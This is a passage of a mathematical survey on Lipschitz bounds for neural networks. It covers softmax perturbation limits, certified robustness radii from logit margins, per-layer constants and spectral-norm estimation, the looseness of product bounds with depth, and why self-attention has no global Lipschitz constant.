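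| Change at ε = 0.1, with L_f ≤ 6 | Spectral norm and softmax constants | Range lemma with D(W) | Log-odds bound at x | Largest real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in p_1 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.030 |
| Total variation | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.030 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.040 |

### Published forms of the bound

The log-odds bound appears in at least three separate literatures. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the version closest to classifiers in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*. They start from the form of softmax used in the worked example, in which p_1 depends only on the differences z_j − z_1 and decreases when any of them grows. Upper limits on the differences therefore give a lower limit on p_1, and lower limits on the differences give an upper limit. Wei and colleagues note that the upper limit on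 p_1 is the same as one that Bitterwolf and colleagues published in 2020 to cap a network's confidence on inputs unlike its training data.

If every difference can rise by at most r, the formula reproduces the log-odds bound. Using a separate limit for each pair of classes can tighten the bound. In the example, z_2 − z_1 can rise by at most 2.83 × 6 × 0.1 ≈ 1.70, and z_3 − z_1 by at most 1.90. With these limits, p_1 can drop by at most 0.24 instead of 0.28.

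For this small network, the exact Lipschitz constants of z_1 − z_2 and z_1 − z_3, as functions of the input, are about 3.61 and 4.61. With these in place of the layer constants, the formula limits the drop in p_1 to 0.031, and the actual drop is 0.030. Nearly all of the slack in the earlier bound therefore comes from the layer-based constant of 6, and little comes from softmax.

The range also arises in differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can alter the probability of any output of a randomised algorithm. A standard tool, the exponential mechanism, gives each possible output a quality score and samples an output from the softmax of a multiple of the scores. Adding or removing one person's record changes the scores, much as noise changes logits. Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*, introduced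 a condition that limits the range of the log-ratios log(p′_i/p_i) over all outputs, and showed that the exponential mechanism satisfies it. For softmax, each log-ratio equals v_i minus a constant shared by all i, so their range is exactly r.

Ordinary differential privacy limits the size of each log-ratio separately. If that limit is r, the log-ratios can lie anywhere from −r to r, so their range can be as large as 2r. Limiting the range itself to r is therefore a stronger condition, by up to a factor of 2.

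Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, go on to argue that the mechanism should be defined by the range of a score change and not by its largest entry. Their example has a score x + y, where x is the data and y the output, each 0 or 1. Adding 10x to the score raises its sensitivity, the largest change in any one score, from 1 to 11. The added term is the same for every output, so the probabilities don't change. This is the privacy counterpart of adding (3, 3) to every row of W. (They remark that they found no such score in the literature, so the example is a warning about the definition, not a report of a common error.)

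The hyperbolic tangent has a geometric origin in the Hilbert metric, which measures the distance between two positive vectors as the logarithm of their largest entrywise ratio minus the logarithm of the smallest. Rescaling either vector doesn't change this distance. For two softmax outputs, the distance H is again r. In *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, Cohen and Fausti (2023) work with tanh(H/4), which stays finite even when H is infinite because one vector has a zero where the other does not. They prove a sharp bound on total variation in terms of this quantity and describe the bound as new. Their result covers general probability measures, not just the finitely many classes needed for the argument above.

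### Convex bounds on softmax

The limits so far are constants that hold for every logit vector in the permitted set but don't show how p_1 depends on the logits within it. Constants are enough if we only need the lowest possible p_1 and all the differences can reach their limits at the same time, but not if softmax is in the middle of a network or a quantity of interest combines several probabilities that can't all reach their extremes together.

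In such cases a verifier searches over all permitted logits for the worst value of the quantity. The search is tractable if the constraints form a convex set, so Wei and colleagues look for convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds on p_1 as functions of the logits. They assume known limits on every logit and hence on every difference z_j − z_1.

Write p_1 = 1/q, with q the sum 1 + Σ_{j≠1} exp(z_j − z_1). Earlier verifiers for transformers replaced both the exponentials and the reciprocal by straight lines. Wei and colleagues keep a curve wherever it already bends the right way and use a straight line only where it doesn't. For the upper bound, they keep q as it is and replace the reciprocal by its chord. If the constant limits on p_1 are p_low and p_high, the result is

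p_1 ≤ p_low + p_high − p_low p_high q.

The right-hand side is concave in the logits, since q is convex and enters with a minus sign. The lower bound comes from replacing each exponential with its chord and keeping the reciprocal.

Writing p_1 as the exponential of its logarithm, −log q, gives better bounds. Because −log q is a concave function of the logits, the upper bound can use it unchanged, and only the exponential has to be replaced by a chord. Wei and colleagues prove that this upper bound is never worse than the reciprocal one, and that the same holds for the lower bound with two classes. With more classes there are exceptions, but they were few in their numerical experiment. In some settings of that experiment, the average gap to the true softmax value was smaller by a factor of 3 or more.

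An example with two classes is enough to show the size of the effect. The difference z_2 − z_1 can lie between −2 and 2, and we evaluate the bounds where the difference is 0 and p_1 is 0.5.

| Bounds on p_1 at z_2 − z_1 = 0 | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Straight lines throughout | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Exponential and reciprocal | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Logarithm and exponential | 0.32 | 0.67 |

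Here, the upper bound made only of straight lines is worse than the constant. The logarithmic bounds still leave an interval about 0.34 wide, which shrinks as the limits on the logits get closer together.

### When the predicted class cannot change

The log-odds bound is sometimes enough to show that the predicted label won't change. If class 1 keeps a probability above 1/2, no other class can overtake it, and in the example the bound guarantees this for noise up to 2.48/19.0 ≈ 0.131. But a class can have the highest probability even when that probability is below 1/2, so comparing logits directly certifies the label in more cases.

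Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the whole map from input to logits, and let the margin be the top logit minus the runner-up. The argument that gave the radius of 0.125 in the worked example then guarantees the predicted class for all noise δ with

‖δ‖ < margin/(√2 L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) state this certified radius in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and observe that softmax can be left out of the calculation. The factor √2 accounts for two logits moving in opposite directions, and its value depends on the norm. If L measures logit changes by their largest absolute value, the factor is 2. Luo and colleagues include a general perturbation bound of this kind in their review, based on Hölder's inequality.

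A refinement uses the rows of W. The difference between the top logit z_1 and another logit z_i has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖w_1 − w_i‖ L_f. Class i therefore can't overtake class 1 while

‖δ‖ < (z_1 − z_i)/(‖w_1 − w_i‖ L_f),

and the certified radius is the smallest of these values over all i. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this version in their experiments. In the example it gives 2.6/(2.83 × 6) ≈ 0.153 for class 2 and 4.7/(3.16 × 6) ≈ 0.248 for class 3, so the radius rises from 0.125 to 0.153. The class with the second-largest logit isn't always the one that determines the radius, since a slightly lower class with a more distant weight vector may be able to catch up sooner.

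With the exact constant 3.61 for z_1 − z_2, the radius would be 2.6/3.61 ≈ 0.72, which is the true distance to the nearest tie.

### Why certificates should use logits

The same argument also works for the probabilities. Softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2 by Nair's theorem, so the probability vector has Lipschitz constant L/2 as a function of the input. The gap p_1 − p_2 between the two largest probabilities therefore changes by at most √2 (L/2)‖δ‖, which gives a certified radius of √2 (p_1 − p_2)/L.

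This is never larger than the radius from the logits. The softmax denominator cancels from p_1/p_2, so the logit margin equals log(p_1/p_2), and the claim reduces to

log(p_1/p_2) ≥ 2(p_1 − p_2).

To prove it, set a = (p_1 − p_2)/(p_1 + p_2), which lies between 0 and 1. Then p_1/p_2 = (1 + a)/(1 − a), whose logarithm has the series

2(a + a³/3 + a⁵/5 + …) ≥ 2a.

And since p_1 + p_2 is at most 1, a is at least p_1 − p_2.

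The two radii nearly agree when two classes are almost tied and share almost all the probability, but they differ more as confidence grows. For L = 1 and p = (0.9, 0.1), the certified radius is 1.55 from the logits and 1.13 from the probabilities. For p = (0.9999, 0.0001), the radii are 6.51 and 1.41. A gap between probabilities can't exceed 1, so the probability-level radius can't exceed √2/L, while the logit margin is unbounded. In the worked example, certifying from probabilities gives a radius of only 0.082, which is too small to guarantee that the label stays the same at ε = 0.1. Certifying from logits with the same layer constants does guarantee it.

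The same weakness appears when the temperature changes. The logit-level radius stays at 0.125, as the previous section showed, but the probability-level radius is 0.082 at temperature 1, 0.102 at temperature 2 and 0.092 at temperature 10.

### How much is lost in practice

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much different sources of looseness shrink the certified radius, using an image classifier trained without any robustness measures. The computed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was 39.9 times the largest gradient they could find anywhere, which was 1.13 times the largest they found near the input in question. The radius implied by that local gradient differed by a factor of 1.82 from the smallest perturbation that the attack program DeepFool needed to change the label.

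Multiplied together, these gaps make the certified radius roughly 1/80 of the perturbation that succeeded. The split is approximate, because a search for steep gradients can miss the steepest, in which case 39.9 overstates the first gap, and DeepFool may not find the smallest successful perturbation. Even so, the computed constant caused by far the largest loss in this network, as it does in the worked example. By these estimates, replacing the global constant with a local one would have gained little until the global constant was computed more accurately.

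## How the constants of the layers multiply

In the worked example, nearly all of the remaining slack came from the product bound of 6 on L_f. The constants of individual layers are usually easy to compute or bound closely, but their product can still be far larger than L_f, because a layer may barely pass on the change that the previous layer amplifies most.

### A constant for each type of layer

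The table covers the common layers except attention, which has no global constant. The values for activation functions, residual blocks and concatenation come from the review by Luo and colleagues.

| Layer | Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm |
|---|---|
| Dense | Spectral norm of the weight matrix |
| Convolution | Spectral norm of the whole map from input image to output image |
| ReLU, tanh, softplus | 1 |
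| Leaky ReLU, ELU (parameter α) | The larger of 1 and α |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 |
| Swish, GELU | About 1.1 and 1.13 |
| Max pooling, separate windows | 1 |
| Average pooling, separate windows of n entries | 1/√n |
| Batch normalisation at test time | Largest factor by which it scales a channel |
| Residual block x + g(x) | At most 1 + L_g |
| Concatenation of g and h | At most √(L_g² + L_h²) |

A convolution is a linear map, so its constant is the spectral norm of the large matrix that turns the entire input into the entire output. The kernel, the small array of weights that the software stores and the layer applies at every position, can have a different norm. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, 1, 1) replaces each entry of a signal with the sum of that entry and its two neighbours. Written as a single-row matrix, the kernel has norm √3, or about 1.73. But the convolution triples every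 entry of a constant signal that wraps round at its ends, so its constant is 3.

Szegedy and colleagues computed the correct norm with the Fourier transform. If the image wraps round at its edges, a convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately. At each frequency it multiplies the vector of input channels by a small matrix with one row per output channel. The norm of the convolution is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. There is also a quick upper bound. When a k × k kernel moves one pixel at a time, each pixel appears in at most k² patches, so the norm is at most k times that of the kernel reshaped into a matrix with one row per output channel. (In one dimension the factor is √k, which gives √3 × √3 = 3 for the example.)

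An activation function acts on each entry separately, so its constant is its steepest slope. GELU and Swish have slopes slightly above 1 over part of their range. Because the constants multiply across layers, twelve GELU layers contribute a factor of about 4.3 to the bound.

Max pooling keeps the largest entry in each window, and its Lipschitz constant is 1 if the windows don't overlap. Szegedy and colleagues give it a constant of 1 on the grounds that its Jacobian only selects some of the input coordinates, but the windows do overlap in AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier they analysed. These windows are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, so one pixel can be the largest in four windows at once. A change to that pixel then appears four times in the output, which doubles the change's Euclidean length, so the layer's constant is 2.

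Batch normalisation rescales each channel by its mean and variance. During training these come from the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the others. At test time the layer uses a stored mean μ_i and variance v_i, and channel i becomes

γ_i (x_i − μ_i)/√(v_i + η) + β_i,

where γ_i and β_i are learned and η is a small number that prevents division by zero. The layer is now a diagonal linear map plus a constant, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of γ_i/√(v_i + η). It is better to merge this map with the preceding linear layer before taking a norm. If the linear layer is diag(10, 1) and batch normalisation then scales the channels by 0.1 and 1, the separate constants multiply to 10, but the merged map is the identity, with constant 1.

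A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch g. By the triangle inequality, the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + L_g, where L_g is the Lipschitz constant of g. The block reaches this bound only if some change in the input changes the branch's output in the same direction. With g(x) = −x/2, the bound is 1.5 but the actual constant is 0.5. A chain of 16 residual blocks, the number in ResNet-50, would have a bound of 1.5^16, about 657, if each branch had a constant of 0.5.

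The bound for concatenation can also be larger than the true constant. If x has two coordinates, and g returns the first and h the second, each function has constant 1 and the formula gives √2. Joining their outputs reproduces x, so the true constant is 1.

Luo and colleagues prove that multiplying the constants along each path from input to output, then adding the products, gives a Lipschitz bound for any network without loops. Two residual blocks with branch constants a and b have four paths, whose products add up to 1 + a + b + ab. This equals (1 + a)(1 + b), the product of the two block bounds. The sum over paths and the block-by-block product are equal whenever each block's constant is itself computed from its paths, although the review describes the block-by-block product as significantly tighter. The product is quicker to compute, since 16 residual blocks have 65,536 paths.

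### Computing a spectral norm

For a large matrix, a full singular value decomposition is expensive, and the standard shortcut is power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv. Its length is the current estimate of ‖W‖.
3. Multiply Wv by Wᵀ, divide the result by its length, and use it as the new v.
4. Repeat from step 2.

Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. The part along the direction with the largest singular value grows fastest, so v turns towards that direction, which is the one W stretches most.

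For a convolution, the matrix W may be too large to write out. Scaman and Virmaux avoid writing it out by observing that WᵀWv is the gradient, with respect to v, of half the squared length of Wv. Automatic differentiation can compute this gradient from the layer's ordinary code.

However, power iteration approaches the norm from below, because its estimate ‖Wv‖ for a unit vector v can't exceed ‖W‖ and is usually slightly less. An unlucky start can also leave the estimate stuck at a lower value. For the example's last matrix, with rows (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1), starting at (1, −1)/√2 gives 2 in every round, but the norm is √6, about 2.449. A random start makes this very unlikely, but the estimate still isn't an upper bound. If the estimate for each of 20 layers is 1% too low, their product is too low by a factor of about 1.22, and a certificate based on it could be false.

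A certificate therefore needs a method that approaches the norm from above. Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced for convolutions in 2023, is one. The Gram matrix of W is G_1 = WᵀW, and its spectral norm is ‖W‖². Setting G_2 = G_1ᵀG_1, G_3 = G_2ᵀG_2 and so on squares the norm each time, so that ‖G_t‖ = ‖W‖^(2^t). The Frobenius norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is easy to compute and never smaller than the spectral norm. Hence

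‖W‖ ≤ ‖G_t‖_F^(1/2^t).

The Frobenius norm of a matrix of rank r is at most √r times its spectral norm, and the root in the formula quickly shrinks this excess. For rank 1,000, ten rounds leave the bound at most 0.34% too high. (A program would rescale the matrices between rounds to avoid overflow and account for the scaling at the end.)

Starting power iteration at (1, 0), the two methods enclose the norm of the example's last matrix as follows.

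| Rounds | Power iteration (from below) | Gram iteration (from above) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.320 | 2.685 |
| 2 | 2.381 | 2.505 |
| 3 | 2.416 | 2.455 |
| 4 | 2.434 | 2.450 |

For a convolution, Gram iteration runs on the small channel matrix at each frequency, and the largest result bounds the whole layer. This bound holds for convolutions that wrap around the edges of the image. Most networks pad the image with zeros instead, but a zero-padded convolution is part of a wrap-around convolution on a slightly larger image, so a bound for the larger convolution also holds for the zero-padded one.

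A cruder bound needs only the first Gram matrix, WᵀW. The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix is at most its largest row sum of absolute values, so ‖W‖ is at most the square root of that sum for WᵀW. Brau and colleagues list a layer called AOL that divides its weights by the square roots of these row sums to keep its Lipschitz constant at or below 1. For a convolution, the row sums can be computed from the correlation of the kernel with itself, without a Fourier transform. The kernel (2, 1, −1) has correlations −2, 1, 6, 1 and −2, whose absolute values add up to 12. This gives a bound of √12 ≈ 3.46, while the exact norm is at most 3.18 for any signal length.

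### The first product bounds

Szegedy and colleagues obtained the product bound in 2013 by applying the composition rule to a network layer by layer. For AlexNet, they listed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutions and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three dense layers. These multiply to about 790,000. The overlapping windows in AlexNet's three pooling layers could raise this by a factor of 8, and its normalisation layers need their own constants.

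Scaman and Virmaux generalised the calculation in 2018 to any function that software can differentiate automatically. With a different set of trained weights for AlexNet, they obtained a bound of 36.2 million. This bound would allow a change of one millionth in the input to move the logits by up to about 36.

The product can also serve as a measure of a network's complexity. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) uses it in a bound on how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data. In the paper's experiment, the product closely tracked the difference between test and training error, but it kept growing after that difference had levelled off.

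### Why the product exceeds the true constant

Write A_1, …, A_K for the weight matrices of a ReLU network. At any input where no unit is exactly at its kink, the Jacobian is

A_K D_(K−1) A_(K−1) … D_1 A_1,

where each D_k is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is switched on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The true Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of this whole expression over the patterns of active units that inputs can produce. The product bound takes the norm of each A_k separately. It therefore loses information about the directions in which successive layers stretch and about which units can be active together.

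In the worked example, the product bound is loose only because it does not account for direction. The 3 of A1 and the 2 of A2 act on different coordinates, so together the layers multiply the first coordinate by 1.5 and the second by 1. ReLU can only remove one or both of these contributions, so the true constant of f is 1.5, a quarter of the product bound.

Using 1.5 for L_f tightens every bound that contains it. The logit differences can change by at most 3.16 × 1.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.47 instead of 1.90. The log-odds of class 1 stay above 2.01, which keeps p_1 above 0.88.

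| Quantity in the worked example | With L_f ≤ 6 | With L_f = 1.5 | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drop in p_1 at ε = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| Largest Euclidean change at ε = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.058 | 0.040 |
| Distance within which the class can't change | 0.153 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Scaman and Virmaux estimate the misalignment in larger networks for an idealised case in which each layer has one dominant singular value and the dominant directions of different layers are random. In a wide layer, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so without an activation very little would pass from one dominant direction to the next. An activation can improve the alignment by switching off units on which the two directions have opposite signs. Even with the best choice of units, the overlap approaches only 1/π as the layer gets wider, so each activation layer reduces the constant by a factor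 of about π compared with the product bound. Five linear layers have four such reductions between them, which multiply to a factor of about 97. Trained layers need not have random directions or one dominant singular value, so this factor can't be used to correct the bound for a real network.

For the same reason, multiplying the weight matrices before taking the norm can give a bound that is too small. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the weights of the two units cancel, so the matrix product is zero. But the function rises with slope 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, where only one unit is on.

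Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, give an example in which all the slack comes from units that can't be active together. Their function on the interval from 0 to 1 is

1/2 − ReLU(x − 1/2) − ReLU(1/2 − x).

The network's output rises from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0, with slope 1 or −1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. Reaching 2 would require both units to respond to the same change, but one is active only to the right of 1/2 and the other only to the left. The function leaves every number from 0 to 1/2 unchanged, so applying it again to its own output has no effect. A chain of m copies therefore still has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its product bound is 2^m, which is over a million for 20 copies.

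Shi and colleagues remove this slack by taking norms only over sets of units that exclude such opposite pairs. Their corrected product equals 1 for any number of copies. But the correction applies only to units whose weights and offsets are exact negatives of each other, so it would do little for a layer without such pairs.

They also note that two sets of weights can compute the same function but have different product bounds. For any positive c, ReLU(ct) equals c ReLU(t), so multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by c and dividing the weights out of it by c leaves the network's output unchanged. In the worked example, halving the first row of A1 and doubling its second row gives diag(1.5, 1), while doubling the first column of A2 and halving its second column gives the identity. The product bound is then 1.5, which is the true constant.

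### How the slack grows with depth

Because the constants multiply, small overestimates at each layer compound. If each layer's constant is 1.5 times too high, the bound for 20 layers is about 3,300 times too high. Doubling the depth to 40 layers squares that factor, to about 11 million.

Scaman and Virmaux measured the effect on two families of ReLU networks, one dense and one convolutional. The dense networks had 20 units per hidden layer and were trained on a synthetic function of only two variables, so a fine grid search could find the steepest gradient almost exactly. The convolutional networks were trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They searched for steep gradients in these networks with simulated annealing, a randomised optimisation method.

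| Layers | Dense: product bound | Dense: largest gradient found | Ratio | Convolutional: product bound | Convolutional: largest gradient found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 6.6 | 5 | 174 | 25.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 | 790 | 22.2 | 36 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 | 45 | 12,141 | 43.6 | 278 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 | 4,500,000 | 107.8 | about 42,000 |

In the ten-layer dense network, the ratio of 1,126 corresponds to a factor of about 2.2 at each of the nine junctions between layers. The convolutional ratios are less reliable, because the search may have missed the steepest gradient. On the ten-layer dense network, simulated annealing found a gradient of 5.8, about a third of what the grid search found. If the steepest gradient of the deepest convolutional network were three times the one found, its ratio would still be about 14,000.

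Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used the largest Jacobian norm over 200,000 images as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger, which is a factor of about 6 per layer if spread evenly over 50 layers. The product bound was already around 10^27 before training, so training alone can't explain its size.

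This gap alone doesn't show which of the two bounds is closer to the true value. Khromov and Singh could check this in a small test with two inputs and three classes. The largest gradient was 135.8 over the training points and 144.2 over a million points spread across the whole input square, while the product bound was 389.1. The gradient was largest along the boundaries between classes, which ran close to training points, so the maximum over the training data came within 6% of the densely sampled value.

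For a larger network they could do only a partial check. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and formed a million weighted averages of them. The Jacobian norms at these new inputs were higher overall, by less than a factor of 2. They conclude that the largest measured gradient reflects a network's sensitivity near realistic inputs much better than the product bound does. The evidence supports that conclusion, but the global constant also covers inputs that look nothing like photographs, and the largest gradient in a sample is not a guaranteed bound.

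Measuring also takes a lot of computation. Khromov and Singh estimate that finding the Jacobians for all 1.2 million ImageNet training images, at a single stage of training, would take almost as much compute as training ResNet-50 once.

### What NP-hardness rules out

The exact constant would avoid all this slack, but Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing it is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two linear layers. They show this for the problem of deciding, from the two weight matrices and a number ℓ, whether the network's Lipschitz constant is at most ℓ. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve this problem for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size.

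A network with a single output shows where the difficulty comes from. Let a_1, …, a_n be the weight vectors of its n hidden units, and let every output weight be 1. At any input, the gradient is the sum of the a_k over the units that are on. If the vectors are linearly independent, every pattern of active units occurs at some input, so finding the Lipschitz constant means finding the subset of vectors with the longest sum. With 30 units, there are more than a billion subsets. The squared length of the sum is a convex quadratic function of the on-off choices, and maximising such functions over a cube is known to be NP-hard, a fact Scaman and Virmaux use in their proof.

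Luo and colleagues cite a result by Jordan and Dimakis that also rules out efficient approximation of a network's Lipschitz constant, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, is that solving certain logic problems takes time that grows exponentially with their size. If it holds, any fast method for computing upper bounds must give very loose bounds for some networks.

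These results concern the worst case over all possible weights, so they don't imply that the constant is hard to compute for every network. The constant of the worked example takes one line to find, and grid search gives a close estimate for small networks with two inputs. Although the general problem is NP-hard, fast methods, such as those based on semidefinite programming, can give a valid upper bound far below the product for a particular trained network. A designer can also choose layers whose constants multiply to a known value, which gives a useful bound without solving the general problem.

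## Attention layers, which have no global constant

Self-attention, the central layer of a transformer, has no finite global Lipschitz constant, unlike the layers in the earlier table. The product bound for a standard transformer is therefore infinite, regardless of the other layers' constants. A finite bound requires either limiting the inputs to the self-attention layer or changing the layer's formula.

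### Why a bounded softmax isn't enough

A self-attention layer takes a sequence of n vectors x_1, …, x_n, called tokens, which stand for pieces of text or patches of an image. Each output is a weighted average of the tokens, multiplied by a matrix V:

y_i = V (P_i1 x_1 + … + P_in x_n), with (P_i1, …, P_in) = softmax(x_iᵀ B x_1, …, x_iᵀ B x_n).

Here B = QᵀK/√k, where Q and K are learned matrices with k rows each. Most transformers run several of these "heads" side by side and combine their outputs linearly.

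Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓ_q norm unless its weights are trivial. The softmax inside the layer has constant 1/2, but two unbounded factors multiply it. First, each score is a product of two tokens, so moving one token changes the score in proportion to the size of the other. Second, the layer applies the resulting attention weights to tokens that can lie arbitrarily far apart.

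Their proof starts with tokens that are single numbers. Take the three tokens (0, a, −a), with B = V = 1, and move only the first one. Its scores are x_1², a x_1 and −a x_1. At x_1 = 0 all three are zero, so each weight is 1/3. The derivative of y_1 with respect to x_1 has two parts. The first token enters the average directly with weight 1/3. It also changes the scores at rates 0, a and −a, and the softmax Jacobian turns this into the variance of (0, a, −a) under equal weights, which is 2a²/3. The derivative is therefore

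1/3 + 2a²/3,

about 67 at a = 10, and it grows without limit as a does. The effect isn't confined to tiny steps. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to about 5.8.

The output is an average of the tokens, so it always lies between the smallest and largest. This limits the size of the jump for given tokens, but nothing in the layer limits how far apart the tokens are. Kim and colleagues also show that adding constant offsets to the queries Qx_i and keys Kx_j doesn't give the layer a global Lipschitz constant.

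### Bounding the inputs

In practice a normalisation layer usually comes before attention. RMS normalisation divides each token by the root mean square of its entries and rescales each coordinate by a learned factor. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean first. Either way, every token ends up in a ball whose radius R depends only on learned parameters. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for tokens in the ball of radius R around zero, the Lipschitz constant of one head is at most

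√3 ‖V‖ √(‖B‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n).

For large R this grows like R²√n. The √n factor arises because all n tokens can attend to the same one. Shifting that token by u then moves every output by Vu, and n equal shifts have a combined Euclidean length of √n ‖Vu‖.

No bound over the whole ball can avoid this growth at realistic lengths. With V equal to the identity, Castin and colleagues prove that the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 for every n up to 1 + exp(2γR²), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of B. For pretrained BERT and GPT-2, γR² is between about 100 and 1,000, so the limit on n is far above any realistic input length. They also give a bound that doesn't depend on n, but it grows exponentially in R² and exceeds 10^89 when R = 10 and the weights are unit.

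Attention is usually less sensitive on typical inputs than on the worst ones. Castin and colleagues fed BERT and GPT-2 extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news collection, and measured the Jacobian norm of individual attention layers. The norm grew roughly like n^(1/4) on these extracts, and like √n on inputs built to be difficult, with one token set against n − 1 copies of another. Pretrained GPT-2 was an exception, as its norm could grow faster than √n even on ordinary text. The researchers suspect that its longer inputs had larger token vectors after normalisation, which would mean R grew with n.

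Normalisation can also amplify noise. Noise that enters earlier in the network must pass through the normalisation layer before it reaches attention, and dividing a token by the standard deviation of its entries amplifies the noise when that deviation is small. *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the Jacobian of layer normalisation grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero, whereas Kim and colleagues state a finite bound for the layer. Both can be right, because software normally adds a small constant η to the variance, and the Jacobian norm is then at most 1/√η if the learned factors are 1. For the common choice η = 10⁻⁵, this bound is about 316 per normalisation layer, and multiplying it across several layers gives a bound too large to be useful.

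### Using the attention weights

A bound over the whole ball ignores where the attention weights actually are. If a token puts nearly all its weight on one other token, softmax hardly reacts to changes in the scores, and the quadratic term in the example almost disappears. Yudin and colleagues build this into a bound on the Jacobian of one head at a given input:

‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖B‖ max_i ‖J_i‖).

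X is the matrix whose rows are the tokens, P is the matrix of attention weights, and J_i is the softmax Jacobian for the weights in row i. The first term covers the direct effect of moving the averaged tokens, and the second covers the effect of the resulting change in the attention scores. ‖P‖ is 1 if every token spreads its attention evenly and √n if all tokens attend only to the same one.

The scalar example shows how much the weights matter. The table compares two inputs that differ by 1 in the first token. The bounds over the ball use R = 10.

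| Limit on the Jacobian norm | Tokens (0, 10, −10) | Tokens (1, 10, −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Castin and colleagues, whole ball | 625 | 625 |
| Yudin and colleagues, whole ball | 348 | 348 |
| Yudin and colleagues, at the input | 134 | 1.51 |
| Actual norm at the input | 67 | 1.41 |

(The second row is an improvement that Yudin and colleagues make to the constant factor in Castin and colleagues' bound.)

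At the second input, over 99.98% of the first token's attention weight is on the token 10, and the bound falls to 1.51. But the Jacobian norm is 67 at an input a distance of 1 away, so the bound at the second input is no guarantee for noise of size 1. A guarantee would also need limits on how far the noise can move the attention weights.

Yudin and colleagues' bound can grow linearly with n in the worst case, which is faster than √n. But on 5,000 ImageNet images, it was tighter than the earlier bounds in every head and layer of a large vision transformer with 196 tokens per image, because the softmax term was small.

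They also turned the softmax term into a training penalty called JaSMin. On CIFAR-100, one version reduced accuracy on unmodified images from 91.1% to 88.8%. Accuracy rose from 27.5% to 32.6% under PGD, a gradient-based attack that could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks with the same limit, it rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%. The penalty reduced the measured Jacobian norms of the whole model, but the accuracy figures come from specific attacks and are not guarantees of robustness.

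### Replacing the dot product

The other remedy is to change the scores so that no restriction on the inputs is necessary. Kim and colleagues replace the product of two tokens with a negative squared distance,

score = −‖Q x_i − K x_j‖² / √k,

and require Q = K. Tokens far from x_i now get almost no weight, so the average can't swing between distant values. In the scalar example with unit weights, the derivative that was 67 at a = 10 never exceeds about 1.65, however large a is.

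Kim and colleagues show that if Q and K differ, the layer again has no finite constant. They also multiply each head's output by a further matrix built from Q, which their proof needs. The resulting layer has a global constant for each sequence length n, but the bound on it grows like log n if one measures changes by their largest absolute value, and like √n log n in the Euclidean norm.

The change did little harm to accuracy in a small test. All models were trained at a fixed learning rate to predict Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, one character at a time. The best standard transformer had a test loss of 1.017 with 8 layers, and training failed beyond 10. With distance-based attention, the best loss was 1.008, with 12 layers. Dividing each attention layer by its bound, to bring its constant down to at most 1, raised the best loss to 1.029, which required 16 layers.

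LipsFormer, an image transformer by Qi and colleagues, uses cosine similarity. It divides each query, key and value vector u by √(‖u‖² + η), which keeps its length below 1. This fixes both causes of the unboundedness, because both the scores and the averaged vectors are now bounded. But the normalized vector can change quickly when u is near zero. In the scalar example with unit weights, when the first token is 0, the derivative is about 1/√η, which is 10 for η = 0.01 and 1,000 for η = 10⁻⁶.

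The proven bound is much larger than that because it contains a term in n²/√η. With n = 49 tokens, η = 0.01 and every other factor equal to 1, Qi and colleagues' Euclidean bound for one head is about 49,000. Nair roughly halves it, to about 25,500, by using the correct softmax constant.

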